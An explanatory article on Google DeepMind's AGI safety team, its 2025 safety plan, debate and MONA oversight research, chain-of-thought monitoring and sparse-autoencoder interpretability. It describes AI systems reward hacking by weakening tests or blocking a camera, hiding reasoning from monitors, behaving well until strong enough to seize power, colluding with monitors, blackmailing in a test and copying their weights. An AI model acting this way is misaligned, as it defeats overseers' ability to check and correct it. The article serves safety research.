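# Google DeepMind's AGI safety teams and their published safety agenda

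## The teams and their 2025 plan for safe AGI

Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) looks for technical ways to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The team published its plan, which is more than a hundred pages long, in April 2025 as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It is still the best place to find the team's overall view, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

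### From two teams to ASAT

*AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) dated DeepMind's first AGI safety team to 2016, six years after the company was founded in London. ASAT grew out of two later teams, which were described in an older recruiting post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment Team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team tried to make highly capable agents do what people want, even when people have trouble telling what that is.

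Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety since 2017, leads the team. In early 2025 the leadership also included Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, as executive sponsor. Seb Farquhar and Shah write the team's public updates, and Neel Nanda leads its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. All seven signed the 2025 plan.

The team is small for its task. In 2024 a member estimated its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, excluding colleagues who work on the safety of current products. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024. Farquhar and Shah (2026) gave no newer headcount in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. The team's members are no longer all in London, and Farquhar and Shah told applicants that most people would be most productive there or in San Francisco.

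By then the research fell into seven areas. Agent control and monitorability covers monitoring what AI agents do, partly by reading their written reasoning. Alignment evaluations test whether a model would sabotage its users' work. In deep alignment, a recent addition, ASAT researchers work with the Gemini teams to improve the training of current models. Amplified oversight is the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give good feedback to a stronger system. Nanda's group works on interpretability, and a frontier safety group assesses severe risks under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a job now shared by many teams across the company. Causal alignment, the most theoretical of the seven, is the study of what can be learned about an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour.

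Some people suspect that AI companies pay for such teams mainly for show. Shah answered in 2025 that DeepMind's founders took an interest in AGI safety when being visibly associated with it hurt a person's prospects. That is decent evidence about the founders but weaker evidence about Google, and the founders' position has since changed. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu began running daily operations from California. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving away from London. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Blueprint for Free Speech reported the same month, in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, that Google was moving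 a separate 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Farquhar and Shah had written of "significant leadership support" for ASAT in July, before either change.

### Some basic terms

A model such as Gemini is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using gradient descent, so that the model's outputs improve on some measure. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model tries out behaviours and the process strengthens those that earn a high score, or reward. The numbers a model computes as it processes an input are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.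 A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What the plan takes for granted

The plan concerns "severe harm", which Shah and colleagues define as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash falls below that threshold and human extinction is far above it, but they leave the exact line to society. For most technologies, they favour releasing in stages and fixing problems as they appear. Developers can't wait for a catastrophe before responding, so they have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the danger, and some of those safeguards will turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues prepare for risks from capabilities they can already foresee. They plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical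 tasks, and leave the new risks that a superintelligence might bring for later.

The teams base their choice of methods on five assumptions. One is that the current paradigm will continue, with large neural networks improving through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. So the teams concentrate on techniques that fit into today's training process. They think longer-term research, such as work on mathematical proofs about AI systems, also deserves investment, but not as a frontier developer's main approach.

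They also see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level, so people will need AI's help to supervise the strongest systems.

The teams are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly if they were needed early.

The fourth assumption is that progress may accelerate. AI systems that automate research could help build more and better ones, which would automate more research. People would then have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so AI may have to take over part of the safety research. Shah and colleagues contrast their plan with an earlier OpenAI plan that centred on automating alignment research. They regard automation as a way to go faster rather than the main goal.

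The last assumption, approximate continuity, limits the fourth. The teams expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The assumption concerns progress per unit of input, so progress per month could still become extremely fast. If it holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and fix them before the next, and the methods need to work only for the next several steps up in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems.

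### Four areas of risk

The plan sorts dangers by who, if anyone, means harm, because the remedy depends on that.

| Area | What goes wrong | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A model gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong | Yes |
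| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Competing developers each cut back on safety so as not to fall behind | No |

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here, covering both a bias that a model picked up in training and a case where training led the model to believe that some harmful act is right. The areas can also overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights to an outside computer.

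Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan because mistakes involve no adversary. Ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, gradual release and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes, should work about as well on AI errors as it has on human ones, and human errors have very rarely caused harm on this scale. They add that this record partly reflects how high they set the bar for harm. The analogy is imperfect, since thousands of copies of one model can all make the same error at once, which people seldom do. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a single developer cannot supply.

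### Keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors

The plan has three steps to counter misuse, which Google carries out through the Frontier Safety Framework. Staff first work out how an attacker might cause severe harm with a model's help, then build tests for the abilities the attacker would need. A model that scores well below a set threshold needs no special safeguards. Staff also forecast when later models will reach the threshold, so that the company has time to prepare.

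When a model has a dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards in layers. Training can teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing the ability would be better, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do it, and it might damage legitimate uses. The developer can also monitor for suspicious use and restrict some abilities to vetted users. It has to guard the weights too, since a thief who ran a stolen copy could bypass all the other safeguards. Shah and colleagues also propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

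Then the company tries to break its own safeguards. A red team, playing the attacker, sees how far it can get towards a harmless stand-in for the real damage. Because real attackers may put in far more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. It should also be independent of the people who built the defences, so that it is less likely to share their blind spots. The exercise produces an estimate of how hard it is to get at the dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues concede that how to turn this into an estimate of overall risk needs further research.

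### Training a model that means well

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which begins with good oversight. Once a model is more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to tell a good output from a bad one, much as an ordinary Go player could not have judged the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help people judge such outputs. It aims for feedback as good as a human supervisor would give if they understood all the model's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect on them. One approach is a debate in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. People can err systematically even on simple questions, so the developer may also have to correct for their biases.

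The developer then trains the model on that feedback. Shah and colleagues think existing methods such as reinforcement learning may be enough, though the model could learn more from each example with richer feedback, such as written criticism of an answer.

The last part is working out where oversight is needed. A model that behaves well in training may behave badly in situations it wasn't trained on. The plan's remedy is to search for cases that make the model fail, partly with automated attacks, and add them to the training. The search would be easier if models could signal their own uncertainty. The plan allows for the fact that no search can cover every case.

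The second line of defence is meant to limit the damage the model could do if it is misaligned anyway, by treating it like an untrusted employee.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for alignment that a developer could use to show that these measures had worked, and they acknowledge the limits of each.

The simplest safety case is an inability case, which is the argument that a system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from tests of the system's capabilities. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety teams judged this kind of argument suitable for the models of the time, but warned that it might soon stop applying.

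A supervision case is an argument that, even if the system tried to cause harm, people or monitoring systems would notice and step in before any harm occurred. Because the monitors may themselves be AI systems, the argument must also hold if a misaligned monitor withholds what it detects.

In an incentives case, the developer argues that the model should have the right goals because training rewarded the right things. But a model can learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and departs from it later. Shah and colleagues do not know how to show that training covered enough of the situations a model will meet in use.

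An understanding case would rest on analyzing the finished model well enough to certify, without checking every input, that it produces only safe outputs. The teams consider this far off but possible in principle if interpretability advances.

So nobody can yet make either of the two arguments that would establish that a model is aligned. The team's later statements fit this reading. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that in the medium term the company would probably use supervision arguments to make the case that Gemini is safe from misalignment when Google uses it internally. By July 2026 Farquhar and Shah expected safety to depend on such measures "in the near future", but they still called alignment the only approach they knew of that might scale to very powerful systems.

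### Pace, governance and two resignations

The plan depends most on the assumption of continuity. Shah defended it to Wiblin by arguing that AI has improved fairly smoothly so far, and that anyone who knows how much computing power and labour will go into AI can roughly forecast the resulting progress. He thinks a runaway loop of AI-driven research is likely at some point, but expects the full explosion to come years after the first automated researchers.

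However, a model's behaviour may change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Shah told Wiblin that a model's tendency to do harm could shift quite a lot between versions, because small changes late in training can have big effects. Even with gradual progress, AI systems at some point go from too weak to seize power to strong enough. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah accepted that a system aware of that point might behave well until it had passed it. He replied that the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems that outperform their supervisors, appear earlier, so researchers can practise on them. That seems right about oversight, but it is less reassuring about a model that is biding its time, because such a model would behave well in every earlier test.

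The "anytime" goal is harder to meet because the company can make only a few safety changes to Gemini at a time. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with several of them. Filters outside the model are quicker to adjust, but they cannot fix everything.

The plan leaves out governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that bind all developers, though Shah and colleagues call it "equally if not more important". In their example, if one company blocks dangerous requests and its rivals do not, an attacker can simply go to a rival. Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, because the two kinds of work are so similar. He does not expect the same for governance, which takes different skills and whose practitioners may not want to hand their work to AI.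 If he is right, acceleration makes the omission more serious, because governance is the part of the problem most likely to fall behind. ASAT does contribute some governance tools, including tests for dangerous capabilities and a method for measuring AI progress over several years.

In September 2026, two members of the safety staff announced that they had left, both citing the pace of AI as a reason. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment, wrote that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophic harm (reported in Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). Chughtai thinks researchers have only a very limited understanding of how to train AI systems to want what people want, and that capabilities are growing faster than that understanding. Chughtai asked AI companies to slow their race, be more open and agree on a pace that society can absorb.

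Josh Engels had worked on alignment stress testing, the part of the plan in which a red team tries to show that one of the plan's assumptions is false, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. He left Google DeepMind for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, a warning that Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026) also quoted. He was particularly worried about companies using AI to build still more capable AI when nobody yet knows how to make systems safe enough for that.

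Alex Turner, a core contributor to the plan, resigned in June for a different reason. According to Nolan, Turner left because Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and he did not object to the research agenda.

Chughtai and Engels disagree with Shah less than the headlines suggest. He too considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify spending a career on preventing it. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no compelling argument that it would happen by default, and he expects safety research largely to keep up, whereas Chughtai thinks it is already falling behind. Engels pointed to recent reports of models colluding with one another, breaking into companies and hiding what they had done, though he granted that no single incident was especially dangerous. Someone who expects AI progress to be continuous could count these as the early, survivable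 failures that developers are supposed to learn from. Engels took them as evidence that today's systems are not aligned well enough to build their successors. The reports of collusion also bear directly on the supervision argument, which fails if the monitors collude with the model they are watching. Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicly answered either Chughtai or Engels.

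## Supervising models that people cannot easily check

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its overseer's mistakes. If the overseer approves a wrong answer because it looks right, the model becomes more likely to give that kind of answer again. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear are a familiar result.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two AI systems as a way to help a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it line by line. The reviewer then picks out one line, a call to an outside library, and claims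 that the library doesn't behave as the first model says. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed, and can reward the right side without having understood the program.

Debate works if an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument, which is not always possible. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to pick one range to challenge and will almost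 certainly pick one that contains no factor. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater splits an easy question into many hard ones. It also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues previously avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check. This loses the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

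In their newer method, prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gets a reward proportional to the error if it is right about the direction, and a penalty if it is wrong. The debate continues with the prover breaking that subclaim down further, until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

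In an example with invented numbers, a prover offers a false ten-step proof with exactly one wrong step, and neither model can tell which step it is. Under the older rules, an opponent who attacks a step at random misses the flaw nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, the estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being right and the whole proof no chance. If the prover picks a step and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 (1 minus 0.9) when the step is right, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when the step is wrong. On average it gains nothing, and it does no better by saying that 90% is too high.

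Suppose that all ten steps are right and the prover can show it, but the estimator still gives the same probabilities. The prover can pick any step, say that its probability is too low, and gain 0.1 every time.

That gain is small given that the estimator was completely wrong about the proof. Small doubts about many steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, so the protocol raises the stakes in each round. How much it must raise them depends on how fragile the argument is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being flipped, the conclusion flips with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For the ten-step proof, ρ is 10. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies show to be effective. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn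 the majority, so ρ is 4.

The theorem has several other assumptions:

- The question has a proof, whether the answer is yes or no, that breaks down into steps a person can settle, and the person settles them correctly.
- Some prover that training could produce knows the answer to every subquestion in a stable breakdown of the problem.
- The estimator can consult the prover's strategy and use somewhat more computing power than the prover does.
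- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to a fixed prover.

Under these conditions the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. If no stable breakdown exists, the judge may reject a true argument, but a dishonest prover still can't expect to win with a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to risk rejecting true arguments rather than accepting false ones because the protocol can't distinguish between them when they are unstable.

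The guarantee quickly becomes harder to use as debates grow. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so arguments would have to be split into only a few subclaims at a time. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff in a debate of depth d is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. That is a very weak signal to train on. The first version also defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

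Earlier experiments by several groups used language models as both debaters and judges and gave some encouraging results on standard datasets. But Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that most of the team's work on amplified oversight was now experiments on debate, and that none of the recent work had been published. So the public case for prover-estimator debate rests on the theorem. It is hard to say how many of the most important questions, such as whether a research plan is safe, have a stable breakdown.

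### What helps a human rater

The theorem assumes that the human verdict at the end of a debate is correct. ASAT studied how well people judge with AI help in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, where raters checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs. According to Shah and Farquhar, raters did much better when an AI system gave them evidence. When it also gave them details such as its reasoning and its confidence, they could trust it too much, and overall accuracy fell.

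This complicates amplified oversight, which aims to give people all of a model's reasons for an output. A rater who reads a fluent explanation may stop checking the evidence. Debate might help, since a second model is rewarded for finding flaws in the explanation, but the fact-checking result doesn't show that debate would solve the problem.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) limited the model to learning plans that the overseer already understands, rather than helping the overseer understand more of what the model does.

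Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a discount that usually makes later rewards count for slightly less. An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible later. That is how a model learns to plan, but it is also how it learns reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way its designers would not want. A model might use its first step to weaken the test that it will face in its second.

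MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each action only on

r(now) + approval

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The model can still carry out long plans, provided that the overseer can see the point of each step. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that pays off later, because the later reward never counts towards the earlier action. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this claim. They also noted that the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

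They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

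In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor caught almost nothing. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

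In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model kept concealing it. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. So the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but is weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor is the cause.

The third was a simple grid world in which a program scored a point by pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, but the program could block the camera's view and score twice. Programs that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera. Even when the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, they could find a planning horizon at which the program did the job without cheating.

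The benefit disappears if the approval depends on results. In the loan setting, when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a frozen model's decision from the rewritten text, the hidden use of nationality came back. The overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without waiting to see how it turns out.

That restriction reduces performance. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints stored answers. And it only removes an incentive, so a model that picked up a bad goal in some other way could still pursue it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they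 think better monitoring is enough. They left measuring the trade-off between safety and performance in realistic conditions to later work.

### Reading the chain of thought

Better monitoring currently means mostly reading the model's chain of thought. When ASAT made this a priority a couple of years ago, it mostly heard that chains of thought were of little use because they were unfaithful, meaning that they did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. There was evidence of unfaithfulness, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

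Shah and Farquhar agree that chains of thought are frequently unfaithful, but reply that this mostly happens on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before writing something down. On a hard enough task it must use the text as working memory, so the text should be informative. Many of the worst things a misaligned model might do, such as planning a complicated sabotage, would presumably be that hard.

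ASAT tested the argument and gave the result in the title of its paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker cited work from METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that chains of thought are more faithful on harder tasks. The speaker thought that researchers had overstated the problem of unfaithfulness by testing models on tasks that don't require a chain of thought. In July 2025 several Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg and Anca Dragan, co-wrote a position paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle describes monitorability as a "new and fragile opportunity".

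The argument from necessity does not establish that people can understand what the model writes. So far they mostly can, because models learn to write from human text. ASAT has built an automatic rater to check whether people can still understand it, and has studied when a developer can train on the chain of thought without making it less readable.

A more serious limit is that a task counts as hard only relative to a particular model. As models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, the argument covers fewer of the dangerous things they could do. One way to track this is to measure opaque serial depth, roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without an intermediate step that people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by ASAT researchers, gives a method for calculating an upper bound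 on this depth for any neural network. Ideally, a model could reason at great length but have a low opaque serial depth, so that most of its reasoning would have to appear in text.

They then applied the measure to DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage over many passes instead of writing one word after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an opaque serial depth of up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, if people can't interpret what the model carries over from one pass to the next. If they can, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The figure for this kind of model therefore depends almost entirely on whether the intermediate drafts mean what they appear to mean, which calculating the depth cannot determine.

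Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter standard for what counts as readable. Using their version of the measure, they found that opaque serial depth had grown only slowly in openly available models over recent years. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure depends on a model's design, so later training barely changes it, even though a model can learn to make better use of the same depth.

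Models seem to be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at deliberately shaping their written reasoning. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at it. Stronger base models were also better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's researchers called both measures imperfect, but expected models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in new models before release. They found that many of these properties were weakening,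 some faster than they had expected.

### The argument over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and safety researchers soon noticed that it seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Later that month, Shah and Dragan published an essay, *The case for reasoning transparency*, through the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for writing about AGI whose essays do not represent Google's official view. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) drew on a Financial Times report to summarise the essay in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*. Shah and Dragan described a worrying decline in Astra's transparency. They argued that competition weakens a company's incentive to keep its models' reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They also thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them for transparency from the start.

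OpenAI does not appear to have answered the essay directly, though it had commented on the issue when it released Astra. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that the company said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, that this was not intentional, and that the model's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI also disputed a report that a new technique for improving performance had made Astra less transparent. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models would continue to get harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

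Shah and Dragan work for one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason to read their criticism with some care. But OpenAI's own researchers and a government institute agree with them on the general trend. Whether a developer can avoid the decline without giving up too much is still in dispute. Shah and Dragan think it can, but a company that sacrificed some performance to keep reasoning readable would need its competitors to do the same.

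ASAT is preparing for the possibility that the chain of thought stops being useful. Shah and Farquhar expect the team would then rely on AI control, the 2025 plan's second line of defence against misalignment. ASAT and Google's security teams have already built monitors into agents that the company uses internally.

### Aligning the models Google has now

For years ASAT left the behaviour of current Gemini models largely to others, preferring methods that might one day work on superintelligent systems. Work on Gemini's immediate priorities took a lot of effort, and the problems seemed a poor guide to future risks.

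Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change of mind. They now think that today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so what works on today's models has a good chance of working on those too. Some choices made now may also be hard to reverse later, such as whether to keep chains of thought readable. And if AI progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini model could be doing the research that produces its successors, so it would need to be aligned. The team's Deep Alignment group therefore looks for changes to Gemini that should still matter in later systems.

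Developers train a model like Gemini in stages. They first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example responses, and then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the fine-tuning stage to a pretrained Gemini. They concluded that most of the safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. This early result surprised the researchers, who warned that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

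Debate and MONA are both meant to fix the incentives in reinforcement learning. If this result is right, that stage of training has so far had little effect on how safely Gemini behaves. The two methods could still matter a great deal later if developers train models on longer tasks that are harder to judge, which is the situation Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers reported that the obvious remedy suggested by this finding, removing the bad examples from the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly. They examined three traits that Gemini had after fine-tuning and other models lacked: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They considered seven possible reasons why filtering fails.

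Adding good examples has worked better. In a later experiment, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, and then on invented conversations in which it displayed them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

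## Interpretability research under Neel Nanda

The 2025 plan gave interpretability research a supporting role. Interpretability methods might help people supervise training and monitor deployed models, and might one day support a safety case based on understanding the model. Neel Nanda's team once focused on that long-term goal and hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team changed direction in 2025, after a year of disappointing work on its main tool, the sparse autoencoder.

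### How a sparse autoencoder works

Early researchers studying a network's hidden units, or neurons, found some that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

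Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to pull such patterns apart in a very small language model. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of features, each of which, researchers hope, matches one concept. It takes the activations x from one layer, for one token (a word or part of a word), and computes

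f = σ(Ex + a)

where E is a matrix of learned weights, a is a list of learned offsets, and σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The list f is much longer than x. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Google's openly available model, x has 3,584 numbers and f can have about 131,000, nearly all of them zero. The few that are not zero are the active features. The SAE then rebuilds the activations:

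x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's pattern, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few patterns plus a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. A higher λ penalizes each active feature more, so fewer features are active but the reconstruction is less accurate. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one.

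In 2024 Nanda's team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, so that outside researchers would not have to pay to train their own. The current version, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models. According to Shah and Farquhar, it also includes skip-transcoders. These predict a layer's output from its input, again using a few features, so they describe a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the state at one point.

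### Beaten by a simpler method

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, so researchers could not directly check whether SAEs had found them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported a practical test instead. They tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and compared the SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

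The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts. They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, to some of the prompts. They made others harmless while keeping the alarming text, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings absent from the training data. The team expected SAEs to do better on this test because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental quirks of its training data.

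The linear probe instead did better than the SAE-based detectors on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features fit it and handled similar prompts well, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost useful information. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one on the originals.

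Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and suspected that more than one applied. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may have represented accidental quirks just as clearly as the real signs of harm, so that nothing steered the detector toward the real signs.

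SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could catch such problems about as well.

Smith and colleagues said they would not have changed course because of this one task alone, but other groups were also getting poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Later work undermined the usual measure of progress by showing that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only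 7–9% of the features while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

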